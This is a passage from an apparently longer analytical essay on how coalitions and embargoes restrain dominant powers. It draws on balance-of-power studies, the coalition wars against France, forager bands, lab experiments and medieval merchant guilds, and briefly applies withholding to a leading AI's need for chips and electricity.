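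Fiammenghi argues that more power makes a state safer at first, then less safe as allies desert it and neutral states mobilize, and then safer again once opposition is hopeless. He estimates that the danger begins when a state holds roughly one-third of all resources. In principle the danger ends at half, the majority threshold of the formal models, but he puts the end at around 45 percent because running an alliance takes resources. This adjustment is plausible, since a coalition with 55 percent loses its advantage over a rival with 45 percent if poor coordination wastes more than about 18 percent of the coalition's strength.

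If these figures are roughly right, an agent is exposed to an effective coalition only while its share is between about 33 and 45 percent. It must grow by about 64 percent to cross that range if the others don't grow. An agent that outgrows the others by 1 percent a year takes about half a century, which leaves plenty of time for diplomacy. At 25 percent a year, it takes little more than two years. Both limits of the range are tentative. Fiammenghi calls the lower one preliminary, and the upper one rests mainly on an allowance for friction.

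The results at sea have drawn more criticism. In a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson, David Blagden objected that the leading sea powers' geographic insularity might explain why others did not ally against them. Water protects an island, but it also makes it hard for the island's army to conquer anyone else. He added that alliances are only one form of balancing. States can also build up their own forces (internal balancing) or counter a superior fleet without building one to match. A count of alliances would leave out Germany's naval building before 1914 and its submarine campaigns afterwards.

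Portugal and the Netherlands, two of the leading sea powers in the study, were not islands, which counts against the case for insularity. But Fiammenghi doubts that they belong in the study, because neither came close to dominating the other great powers, and those powers would have had little reason to unite against them. Without these two, the remaining cases are mainly Britain and the United States, and it becomes very hard to separate the effect of sea power from that of being surrounded by water. Blagden's point about other forms of balancing is sound, but it is a weaker objection here, because states that arm separately have not formed a coalition.

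Levy and Thompson concluded that dominant land powers threatened other states simply by being strong, while dominant sea powers threatened them through their actions. Coalitions on the continent thus responded largely to strength, and a well-behaved state with 40 percent of Europe's military resources would still have had reason to expect one. The occasional coalitions against sea powers were more like sanctions, since they followed particular acts. This suggests that agents can tolerate a very strong neighbor and judge it by its conduct if it cannot easily take what they value most.

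All of this evidence comes from one group of states that faced only a handful of would-be hegemons in five centuries. Much of it concerns the coalitions against France, which the next section covers. Levy and Thompson thought that Europe's arrangements were distinctive and that the pattern would probably not hold elsewhere.

### Eight cases outside modern Europe

Balance-of-power theory mostly does not hold outside modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues noted that scholars had devised the theory to explain modern Europe, so European evidence could not show whether it applied to other systems. They assembled eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years in all: Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities and Persia, two aspects of the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

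The editors counted an action as balancing only if it was aimed at the potential hegemon, not merely at a local rival. They counted a system as hierarchical when one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. The contributors also looked for failed attempts to balance, since a theory can predict states' behavior correctly even if it gets the outcome wrong. They found hegemony "over and over again" and no general tendency toward balance. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon also saw strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

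Weaker states have balanced against stronger ones, and it sometimes worked for a while. In 853 BC about a dozen rulers, including those of Damascus and Israel, fought the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III at Qarqar in Syria. He claimed a great victory but did not take Damascus. About 120 years later, Damascus and Israel were trying to rebuild such an alliance when Judah asked Assyria for help against them.

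A companion article traced the variation largely to two things that balance-of-power theory leaves out. One was whether a rising state could govern what it conquered. A conqueror that could raise taxes and soldiers from new provinces grew stronger with each victory, while one that could not soon faced rebellions and rising costs. The other was whether the system could expand. New states on its edges could restore a balance that older members had lost, as Russia and the United States later did for Europe. Where no outsiders remained, a hegemon that defeated its neighbors had no rivals left.

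If the article is right, coalitions in Europe may have succeeded partly because conquests there were hard to absorb and because new powers kept arriving. Neither factor has much to do with how willing the weaker states were to cooperate. A group of agents without those advantages would have to organize better than the Europeans did.

Ideas about legitimate order also mattered in some of these systems. In East Asia, Korea and Vietnam accepted the suzerainty of Ming China, a formal superiority under which they largely governed themselves. Others are unlikely to form a coalition against a dominant agent whose position they regard as proper. Norms can also work against dominance. Kaufman and colleagues cite Robert Jackson's argument that international acceptance of national self-determination, together with nationalism, was critical in dissolving the European colonial empires after the Second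 World War. Those empires were far stronger than most of the peoples they ruled, but two world wars had also weakened them, so it is difficult to isolate the norm's contribution.

### Forager bands

Small groups of people have a better record than states. In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm published a survey of reports on how people in 48 small-scale societies treated anyone who tried to dominate them. People began with criticism and ridicule. If that failed, they might ignore the offender's orders, move away without him, expel him or kill him. Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file jointly dominate those who would otherwise dominate them.

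Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, recorded an extreme case in which a community ambushed a man named /Twi, who had killed three people. The men shot him in daylight with many poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears. Attacking together meant that no one had to go first, and his relatives had no single killer to blame because everyone had taken part.

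Boehm's survey is good evidence that people can discipline the strong. It cannot show how often resistance failed, because he was looking for reports of successful resistance. The conditions were also unusually favorable. Members of a band know one another, see most of what happens and can talk it over at length without the offender. Above all, the strongest hunter is never stronger than all his punishers together. He is only somewhat stronger than the next strongest, and a poisoned arrow or an attack during sleep removes most of that advantage.

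### Unequal punishers in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the strength of punishers and the chance of retaliation. Many use a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their money. Cooperation usually decays in this game but recovers if players can pay a small fee to reduce the earnings of those who gave little.

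In an experiment reported in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis added a further stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and the groups earned less than groups that had no means of punishment. All the players were equally strong, so a fairly modest risk of retaliation was enough to undo the enforcement.

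Inequality alone did less harm. In 2010 Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace gave some members of a group more effective punishments than others. These groups cooperated about as well as groups of equals whose punishments were as effective on average. The stronger players punished more and earned more, but they contributed about as much as the weaker ones. Their strength gave them little protection, since the others could still punish them.

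In 2015, Jonathan Bone and colleagues paired strong and weak players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them brought no further improvement, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate. However, no coalition could form because the game had only two players, and the researchers suggested that strong punishers might do better in larger groups.

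In a 2019 experiment with more than 4,000 participants, Lucas Molleman and colleagues examined how each person's decision to punish depended on what somebody else did. The most common preference was to punish only if another person did too, especially among people who were reluctant to punish first. A coalition of such people could grow quickly once someone had acted, so a strong violator has good reason to retaliate against the first person who tries, to deter the rest.

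## The coalition wars against France, from Louis XIV to Napoleon

Between 1688 and 1815, coalitions of European states fought nine wars to stop France from dominating the continent. They wore down Louis XIV in two long wars, lost five wars in a row to revolutionary France and Napoleon, and then defeated Napoleon twice.

### The wars against Louis XIV

France under Louis XIV had about 20 million people, roughly four times as many as England. The historian John Lynn estimates that its army reached about 340,000 men in the 1690s, and no single opponent had half as many. In 1688 Louis invaded the Rhineland, expecting a short campaign that would confirm his recent gains. Instead he fought the Nine Years' War against a Grand Alliance of Austria, the Dutch Republic, England, Spain, Savoy and several German states. France won most of the large battles on land but could not decisively defeat its opponents.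 Bad harvests and war taxes caused a famine that killed more than a million French people in 1693 and 1694.

Louis got out of the war partly through a separate deal with the Duke of Savoy. In 1696 he offered the duke the fortress of Pinerolo, which France had held for more than sixty years, and Savoy changed sides. That closed the Italian front, and the other allies made peace at Ryswick the next year. Louis kept Strasbourg, but he gave up Luxembourg, Lorraine and several fortresses on the Rhine, and he recognized his most persistent enemy, William III, as king of England.

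The peace lasted only four years. In 1700 the last Habsburg king of Spain left his whole empire to Louis's grandson Philip, and Louis accepted the inheritance. Austria, England and the Dutch Republic formed a second Grand Alliance in 1701. Portugal and Savoy entered the War of the Spanish Succession on the French side but switched to the allied side in 1703. By 1709 Louis was ready to give up most of what he was fighting for, but the allies also demanded that he help drive his grandson out of Spain. He refused, and the war went on for several more years.

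The War of the Spanish Succession finally ended because the allies' interests changed. They had been trying to put an Austrian prince, Charles, on the Spanish throne. In 1711 Charles's brother died and Charles inherited Austria, so an allied victory would have created a new dominant power. Britain's government, which already wanted peace, negotiated secretly with France, although the treaty of alliance forbade separate talks, and in 1712 it ordered its general in the Low Countries to avoid battle. States in Wagner's model similarly abandon a partner whose success would make it too strong.

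Under the treaties of Utrecht (1713) and Rastatt (1714), Philip kept Spain and its American colonies but renounced his claim to the French throne. Austria took the Spanish Netherlands, Milan and Naples, and Britain took Gibraltar, Minorca and territory in North America. The allies had failed to remove Philip but had made it much less likely that France and Spain would share a king.

### Five defeats in a row

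The French revolutionary government introduced mass conscription in 1793, and a year later it had about 750,000 men under arms. Seven coalitions fought France between 1792 and 1815. Britain belonged to all of them, joining the first in 1793.

| Coalition | Main continental members | Large monarchies that stayed out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–1797 | Austria, Prussia, Spain, Dutch Republic | Russia | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
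| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Prussia | Russia withdrew, Austria made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia, Sweden | Prussia | Austria made peace after Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–1807 | Prussia, Russia | Austria | Both made peace at Tilsit |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Spain, Portugal | Prussia, Russia | Austria made peace after Wagram |
| Sixth, 1813–1814 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden | None after August 1813 | Napoleon abdicated |
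| Seventh, 1815 | Prussia, Austria, Russia | None | Napoleon lost at Waterloo and abdicated again |

In each of the first five wars, at least one of the three large continental monarchies stayed out. Those that fought often had other aims. Prussia left the First Coalition partly because it wanted its army in the east, where it was dividing up Poland with Austria and Russia. In 1799 an Austrian army marched out of Switzerland toward the Low Countries instead of helping the Russians. The French then crushed a Russian force of about 30,000 at Zurich, and the tsar withdrew from the war. In a response published by H-France, the historian Frederick Schneid also counts Britain's pursuit of its own interests on the continent among the causes of the Second Coalition's collapse.

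Prussia's conduct in 1805 and 1806 shows how Napoleon could defeat his opponents one at a time. Leggiere (2003), in *From Berlin to Leipzig*, describes a treaty of November 1805 in which Prussia promised to join Austria and Russia with 180,000 men unless Napoleon accepted its terms within four weeks. That was more than twice the number Napoleon had at Austerlitz, where he beat the Austrians and Russians before the Prussians had delivered their ultimatum. He then made Prussia annex Hanover, the homeland of the British royal family, and Britain declared war on Prussia.

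A few months later the Prussians learned that Napoleon had offered to give Hanover back to the British king. They went to war in the autumn of 1806, before the Russians could reach them, and lost 165,000 men in little more than a month. The peace of Tilsit cut Prussia's population from about 9.8 million to 4.9 million. Prussia would probably have fared better if it had fought in 1805, but waiting seemed safer at the time.

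### Austria's choice in 1813

Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with almost 600,000 men. Only 93,000 returned, by Leggiere's figures. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, but Napoleon raised a new army and defeated the Russians and Prussians twice in May. Both sides then accepted an armistice, which lasted until August.

Austria used the armistice to offer mediation. Its conditions for opening peace talks included the partition of the Duchy of Warsaw, a French satellite in Poland, and the return of Austria's Adriatic coast. Napoleon refused to make major concessions, and Austria joined the coalition on August 12.

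The Austrians made up about 127,000 of the roughly 500,000 men in the three main allied armies. Without them the coalition would have had about 373,000 against Napoleon's 422,000. Austria was therefore close to being an essential state in the Niou-Ordeshook model, and Napoleon had a strong reason to win it over with concessions.

Napoleon may have had reasons to refuse the allies' conditions. Accepting them would only have opened negotiations, and the allies could then have asked for more. Sked, in *Austria, Prussia and the Wars of Liberation, 1813-1814*, adds that Napoleon thought the French would accept him as their ruler only while he kept winning. If so, a concession that would have done France little harm looked dangerous to its emperor. The coalition of 1813 grew as large as it did partly because Napoleon refused to make the kind of deal that had saved Louis XIV.

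### Subsidies and the Trachenberg plan

British money made it easier for its allies to fight. Britain paid them £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million over the next ten years (Whiteneck 2001, *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*). During the armistice of 1813, it agreed to subsidies worth £7 million for Russia and Prussia, which promised in return not to make a separate peace. Sweden got £1 million for sending 30,000 men. Britain could not land an army large enough to defeat France, so it paid states that had such armies but could not afford to keep them in the field.

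The allies also changed how they fought. In July 1813 the Russian, Prussian and Swedish rulers met at Trachenberg, a castle in Silesia, and agreed to surround the French in Saxony with three armies. If Napoleon marched against one army, it would retreat while the other two attacked his flanks and supply lines. The allies would fight his marshals whenever they could but avoid Napoleon himself until they had combined their forces. One of the tsar's advisers, the former French general Jean Moreau, had given similar advice: "Expect a defeat whenever the Emperor attacks in person."

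Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the allied strategy. Sked argues that the allies followed a plan by the Austrian chief of staff, Joseph Radetzky, under which all three armies would retreat from Napoleon. In Sked's reading, the Trachenberg version required only the army in Silesia to retreat.

The plan suited a coalition, whoever devised it. Earlier allies had hesitated to fight first because Napoleon might destroy them before help came. Now the army he attacked could withdraw, which made going first much less dangerous. The allies also mixed their troops, partly to limit acts of national self-interest. A government that wanted to leave the war could no longer just march its own army home. The army in Silesia, for example, had a Prussian commander, Gebhard von Blücher, but almost two-thirds of its men were Russian.

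The plan worked quickly. Within two weeks of the end of the armistice, the allies had beaten one French marshal near Berlin, another on the Katzbach River and a French general at Kulm. The French lost about 15,000 men in each of the last two battles. But when the main allied army attacked Dresden in late August, Napoleon arrived and the allies lost more than 30,000 men.

In October the three armies met at Leipzig. Sked puts the allied force at 361,000 and the French at 202,000. The allies lost 54,000 men, or 15 percent of their force, and the French lost 60,000, or 30 percent. The coalition lost almost as many men as Napoleon despite having nearly twice his numbers, but only the coalition could sustain such losses.

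### The Treaty of Chaumont

The coalition nearly broke up after its greatest victory. The king of Prussia saw no point in crossing the Rhine. The tsar wanted to make Sweden's crown prince, Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, king of France, and the Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, threatened to stop the war over this plan. In February 1814 Blücher advanced on Paris without keeping in touch with the main army, and Napoleon defeated his scattered corps one after another. The allied rulers asked for a ceasefire, and Napoleon responded by toughening his peace terms.

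The allies then bound themselves more tightly in the Treaty of Chaumont, dated March 1, 1814, and printed in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make peace only by common consent. Britain would pay £5 million for the year, split equally among the other three in monthly installments. If France later attacked any of the four, each of the others would send 60,000 men. Britain could instead pay £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, or £1.3 million for a full contingent. The alliance was to last twenty years.

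The ban on separate peace is the best-known part of the treaty, but it was not new. The Grand Alliance of 1701 had one, and Britain broke it. Prussia promised Britain in 1793 not to lay down its arms alone, but did so in 1795. New conditions supported the promise in 1814. All four powers already had armies in the field, a member that left could expect to lose its monthly payments, and those that stayed would have protection after the war. The ban faced only a short test, since the allies entered Paris on March 31 and Napoleon abdicated in April.

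### How strong France was

France was stronger than each of its rivals on land, but never stronger than all of them together. In August 1813 Napoleon had about 44 percent of the troops in the German campaign, below the majority threshold of the formal models. For most of the period France was in the middle grade, stronger than any coalition likely to form. These wars are therefore evidence that a coalition can overcome its divisions, but they provide little evidence about whether a weaker side can discipline a stronger one.

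France came closest to outweighing the rest of the continent in 1812. Napoleon had beaten Prussia and Austria so thoroughly that both states, which might have joined a coalition against him, instead sent troops to help him invade Russia, 20,000 from Prussia and about 30,000 from Austria. An agent that defeats its opponents separately can in this way turn a political obstacle into a military one, because the coalition that might have stopped it earlier is now too weak.

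Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 failed because of the country's size, its army's resistance, and his problems with supplies and weather. The coalition of 1813 formed after that defeat, so it was only partly responsible for his fall. If he had not invaded, Prussia and Austria might have remained his reluctant allies for years.

It is also unclear how far these wars were sanctions. The Treaty of Chaumont gave "a just balance of power" as one of its aims, and a state can upset the balance without breaking any rule. But Schneid argues that Austria and Russia began to consider their options before 1805 because Napoleon had violated the peace treaty he made with Austria in 1801. Fear of French power and anger at broken agreements both gave states a reason to oppose France, so we cannot tell from these wars which did more to bring the coalition together.

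### Whether states balanced at all

The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that balance-of-power theory gets this history wrong. In his account, threatened states often joined the stronger side, stayed neutral to avoid the threat, or tried to remove its cause through a general agreement. The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo reached a similar conclusion about the Napoleonic period. Britain, Russia and the other powers had far more resources than France, yet they failed to combine them until after France's defeat in Russia. Rosecrance and Lo thought that Napoleon's threats and rewards had kept them from uniting.

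Whiteneck replied that most of these states had tried to resist and had simply lost. A government that signs a treaty with French troops near its capital is surrendering, which is different from joining the winning side for profit. Whiteneck lists ten departures from the coalitions and traces eight of them to defeat, invasion or the threat of invasion. (The list misdates Prussia's first exit, which came in 1795 and owed a good deal to Poland.)

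Whiteneck argues that British leadership decided whether states fought, and expresses this as a game that ranks each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In it, France always does better by threatening a state than by rewarding it. A threatened state with no British support ranks staying out at 2 and joining the coalition at 1. If Britain commits money, ships and troops, staying out falls to 1 and joining rises to 4. Whiteneck chose these rankings, so the game clarifies the argument but doesn't test it.

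Schroeder's objection holds up well for the smaller German states. Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg took former Austrian lands from Napoleon and fought on his side until 1813. It also fits Prussia, which stayed neutral for a decade and received far more land and people in compensation than it had lost to France. Austria's record supports Whiteneck, because Austria fought in six of the seven coalitions and went back to war after losing in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809.

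The disagreement is partly about how long a period to consider. Over a generation, the great powers kept returning to the fight against France, but in any given year before 1813, at least one of them was usually neutral, defeated or allied with France. For a state facing a French army, these absences mattered more than the powers' eventual return to the war.

### The price in lives and years

Resistance was slow, deadly and expensive. In a 1983 survey of great-power wars, Jack Levy put battle deaths at about 680,000 in the Nine Years' War, 1.25 million in the War of the Spanish Succession and 2.5 million in the wars of 1792 to 1815. These figures are rough and leave out most civilian deaths. Waterloo came 23 years after the revolutionary wars began, and Britain's national debt roughly tripled in that time.

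Some coalition members suffered more than others. The Dutch Republic joined the First Coalition in 1793. French troops overran the country two years later, and Napoleon annexed it in 1810. The Dutch regained their independence when the French withdrew in 1813, but the coalition had been unable to protect them for almost two decades.

### Letting France back in

The victors chose not to break France up. The peace of May 1814 left it with slightly more territory than it had in 1792 and imposed no indemnity. Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815, and much of the French army joined him. After Waterloo the allies set harsher terms. France had to return to its borders of 1790, pay an indemnity of 700 million francs and accept up to 150,000 foreign troops for as long as five years.

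The second peace was much more lenient about territory than about money. Napoleon had charged Prussia 140 million francs after Tilsit, or about 28 francs for each remaining inhabitant. The indemnity of 1815 came to roughly 24 francs per person in France, which also had to pay for the occupation. But the allies left France almost all its territory, whereas Tilsit had taken half of Prussia's population.

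Prussia, the Netherlands and some of the smaller German states had wanted to take much more. Davis's *Victims of Success?* explains why they did not get their way. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, expected France to regain its strength whatever the allies did and thought annexations would give it a reason to seek revenge. The tsar wanted France to stay strong enough that Austria and Prussia would still have to cooperate with Russia. Restraint also gave the French a reason to comply. Louis XIV had fought on in 1709 when the allies' terms became intolerable, and a France facing partition might have done the same.

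At the Congress of Vienna (1814–1815), the allies strengthened the states on France's borders. They united Belgium with the Netherlands, gave Prussia much of the Rhineland and added Genoa to the kingdom of Sardinia. They also quarreled over Poland and Saxony so badly that in January 1815, only nine months after Napoleon abdicated, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive treaty with France against Russia and Prussia.

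Davis argues that the alliance survived its victory, contrary to balance-of-power theory, and the record after 1815 largely supports this. The four powers renewed their alliance in November 1815. In 1818 they withdrew their troops from France, two years early, and admitted France to their regular consultations. In 1823 a French army marched into Spain, with the approval of Austria, Prussia and Russia, to put down a liberal government and restore the king's full powers.

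## Withholding what the stronger agent needs

The coalitions that stopped Louis XIV and Napoleon had to match French armies in the field. A group too weak to do that may still punish a stronger agent by refusing to deal with it, if the agent profits from those dealings. Medieval merchants were in this position whenever they traded abroad, because a foreign ruler could rob them or let his subjects do it. In the English port of Boston, in or shortly before 1241, a merchant from Flanders accused an Englishman of not repaying a loan. English merchants dragged the Fleming and five others from their lodgings, beat them and put them in the stocks.

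However, merchants could stay away. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders a tariff of 10 percent rather than the 5 percent that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler dropped the extra charge.

### The merchant guild model

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, modeled this relationship as a game between a ruler who controls a trading city and a large number of identical merchants, who decide in each period whether to come. The ruler taxes their trade and owes them protection, which is costly to provide. He can protect some merchants and abuse others, and the merchants can respond only by staying away in future.

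Let G be what the ruler gains from an abuse, and V the net revenue he loses in every later period because merchants stay away. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to each period relative to the one before. The lost revenue adds up to δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, so abuse does not pay when

G < δV / (1 − δ).

Suppose 50 merchants bring goods worth 25 units a year. The ruler takes 10 percent in tax and spends 6 percent on protection, which leaves him 1 unit a year. If his discount factor δ is 0.9 and all the merchants leave for good, he loses 9 units. If only one leaves, taking 2 percent of the revenue, he loses 0.18. Seizing that merchant's goods gains him 0.5, which is more than he loses if only the victim leaves but far less than he loses if everyone does.

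This condition does not depend on military strength, so a ruler with ten times as many soldiers loses just as much from an empty port. Withholding can therefore work even against an agent stronger than all the others together, if the agent needs something from them (in the case of a leading AI, perhaps chips or electricity). The agent also has to care enough about the future. A ruler who is desperate for money or expects to lose his throne might have a δ of 0.3. He would then lose only 0.43 from a complete embargo, which is not enough to protect goods worth 0.5.

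In the example, even a patient ruler would do better to seize all the goods in port and accept the embargo if more than 36 percent of the year's goods were there at once. An embargo threatens future dealings, so it cannot restrain an agent that can gain more from a single seizure than from those dealings.

### Why the victim cannot do it alone

In this example, the prospect of losing one merchant would deter the ruler from small abuses, because he saves only 0.03 by leaving that merchant unprotected and would lose 0.18 if the merchant left. But Greif and colleagues showed that this safeguard disappears as trade expands, because each additional merchant adds less to total trade than the one before. At the efficient volume, where the total value of trade is greatest, the last merchant adds nothing, because the others could handle almost all of the same business.

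To put numbers on this, suppose that trade falls by the square of the share of merchants who leave.

| Merchants who stay away | Fall in trade | Ruler's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The victim only | 0.04 percent | 0.0036 |
| 10 of the 50 | 4 percent | 0.36 |
| All 50 | 100 percent | 9 |

The ruler now profits from neglecting a merchant if only the victim leaves. Ten merchants leaving together would be enough to stop him. But gossip cannot replace an organization in the model, because each merchant is a negligible part of the market. If news of an abuse reaches, say, ten times as many merchants as suffered it, the ruler can choose so few victims that losing everyone who hears would hardly affect him.

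A guild changes the calculation by announcing an embargo to all merchants. The ruler then has to compare what he would save by protecting nobody with the whole of his future revenue. If τ is the tax and c the cost of protection, both per unit of trade, honesty pays when

c ≤ (τ − c) × δ / (1 − δ).

In the example, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.36. A higher tax makes the ruler more trustworthy, since he has more to lose. The ruler may also welcome the guild, because merchants who expect abuse will not come. King Edward I complained in 1283 that many merchants were avoiding England for this reason.

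### Breaking the embargo

So far the guild only makes announcements, and merchants obey because they expect the ruler to cheat anyone who trades during an embargo. Greif and colleagues found this expectation implausible. A ruler who has lost most of his trade has good reason to treat the few remaining merchants well, because each has become more valuable to him, and so they can trust him. In the example, he could credibly promise protection to about 45 of the 50 merchants, and the embargo would cost him less than 1 percent of his revenue. The guild therefore needs some way to punish members who break the embargo.

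German merchants took decades to develop an organization that could enforce a boycott, according to Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. In 1280 they and most other foreign traders left Bruges, in Flanders, because of repeated abuses, and two years later they returned under a new agreement. Bruges respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but ignored its promises to the Germans. The Germans' local office had authority only over merchants who were in the city, so if they left, it could not stop others in Germany from taking their place.

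In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, a group of German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers, and a famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of all German trading offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges by themselves, and this time the city honored the resulting agreements.

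By 1358 the towns had formed the league known as the Hansa, and they threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke a new embargo of Bruges. The city offered special privileges to Cologne, a member, which refused, and to Kampen, an outsider, which accepted. Bruges came to terms in 1360. The merchants and the target were much the same in the 1280 embargo and the later ones, so comparing them provides good evidence that discipline within a coalition matters.

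Genoa had less success with Tabriz, a Persian city on the route to India and China. The ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later he promised compensation and better treatment, but the embargo had not given him enough reason to keep his promise. When the merchants came back, they were robbed and many were killed, with losses of 200,000 lire.

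Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute that guilds had to coerce their members. They noted that merchants usually demanded compensation and resumed trade when they received it, and they added this demand to the model. A ruler who has saved 0.03 by neglecting a merchant can end the embargo a year later by paying about 0.033, and all 50 merchants will return. Because he can recover everyone's trade so cheaply, he has little reason to cultivate a few embargo breakers. Potential breakers know this, expect him to cheat them, and stay away voluntarily. An embargo that the ruler can end on clear and affordable terms may therefore hold together better than one meant to last forever. However, the Hansa's threats of expulsion suggest that its leaders did not rely on this logic alone.

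### Substitutes and compulsion

An embargo also fails if the ruler can get the same thing elsewhere. If outsiders replaced 95 percent of the lost revenue in the example, a complete embargo would cost the ruler 0.45 instead of 9, and seizing one merchant's goods would be profitable again. Norway was vulnerable because it could not easily replace German grain. The Maghribi traders could leave Sicily because they had another market in Tunisia. A coalition whose members have no such alternative may run out of money before the ruler does.

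The merchants also have to be free to leave. Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, pointed out that the model assumes a merchant who stays away loses only the profits of trade. That assumption is reasonable for foreigners but not for merchants who live under the ruler's jurisdiction, because he can punish them for refusing to trade. A ruler too weak to punish them would also be too weak to rob them, so a local guild could not solve the problem in either case.

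Military strength still matters when it lets the stronger agent force others to supply what it needs. Bruges could coerce foreign merchants who were in the city, but it could not send soldiers to Lübeck to make the merchants there load their ships. Distance and the strong walls of medieval towns helped protect them. An agent that could reach its suppliers at home might break a boycott by forcing them to work, although it would have to pay for guards and the work might be poor.

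### Whether guilds really protected trade

Historians have disputed much of the guild account. Dessí and Ogilvie argue that most merchant guilds were local associations with monopolies at home, and that only a minority operated abroad. Those that did often relied on their own governments. After the ruler of Ceuta, in North Africa, confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa attacked with its fleet instead of declaring an embargo. Dessí and Ogilvie think that rulers recognized guilds mainly because guilds paid for their monopolies, and these payments brought in more revenue than unreliable tax collectors could.

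Guilds could also make trade more dangerous. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, describes how 1,000 members of the Pisan guild in Constantinople attacked a Genoese guild of 300 in 1162 and looted goods worth 30,000 bezants. When guilds obtained guarantees of safety, these covered only their own members. In Ogilvie's view, the most successful trading centers had rulers who protected all merchants. The ruler of Champagne, in France, declared in 1148 that attacks on merchants traveling to his fairs meant "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". He and his successors backed this up with highway police and military force.

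Greif replies that the monopoly theory does not explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organize, or why trade grew afterward. Genoese trade with North Africa, for example, more than doubled after a security agreement in 1161. But Greif notes that this agreement held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, so it is weak evidence for the power of embargoes.

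Another problem, as Von der Fehr and Harbord show, is that the model's main result depends on how much a ruler saves by neglecting a merchant. If he saves only the cost of protecting one more merchant, merchants acting alone can protect trade as well as a guild can. The guild is still necessary if rulers profit by seizing goods, as happened at Tabriz.

These criticisms weaken the claim that merchants needed guilds more than the idea that dependence restrains stronger agents. The ruler of Champagne protected merchants because he needed their business, which is the model's central mechanism, and he apparently did so without a guild to threaten him. It is harder to tell how often the threat of an embargo deterred abuse, because successful threats leave little evidence and the recorded embargoes are cases where the threat failed.

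A coalition that can withhold trade to punish abuse can also withhold it to extract concessions. Greif acknowledges that the Hansa, once its members' property was safe, used its power to defend its privileges and crush rival traders. It was then breaking a norm against coercion with the same power it had used to enforce that norm. Modern trade sanctions can be abused in the same way.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

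People who cannot leave may still be able to discipline a ruler by withholding cooperation, since most rulers need subjects to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defense of citizens' rights as a problem of coordination. A ruler cannot get away with violating those rights if enough subjects withdraw their support, but each subject will resist only if others are likely to. Subjects may fail to coordinate because they disagree about the ruler's limits, or because a violation that harms some benefits others.

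*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a simple version of this game. A leader can take 6 units from one of two subjects. Taking them destroys half, and the leader gives 1 of the remaining 3 units to the other subject. The leader fails only if both subjects resist, and resisting has a cost whether or not it succeeds. A selfish beneficiary keeps the payment and does nothing, so the victim has no reason to resist either. The leader gains 2 units, and the two subjects together lose 5.

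Weingast applied the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had been able to act against the Whigs with support from the Tories, the other main political grouping. James II then turned on the Tories too, and leaders of both sides combined to remove him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch could not do. In Weingast's account, such an explicit list makes later resistance easier because each group knows which acts the other will regard as violations.

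The merchants faced the same difficulty, because medieval agreements were often ambiguous and news traveled slowly. In 1261 merchants from five Flemish and neighboring towns agreed to boycott any English wool dealer who cheated one of them and refused to make amends, and they appointed a man in each town to judge complaints. The privileges that Bruges granted in 1360 were detailed so that neither side could interpret them to suit itself. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to a ruler's own administrators. If human rights laws are common knowledge, an official given an illegal order can expect colleagues to recognize it as illegal too, which may make refusal safer.

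Even with a shared rule, a leader can divide people. Weingast emphasized that subjects who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to resist together, but Cason and Mui point out that the leader also learns who resisted. In their experiments, leaders picked out beneficiaries who had sided with a victim and made them the next victims. Even with repeated play, leaders used divide-and-conquer tactics at least half the time. When the experimenters reshuffled participants' labels each round so that leaders could not identify earlier resisters, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often.

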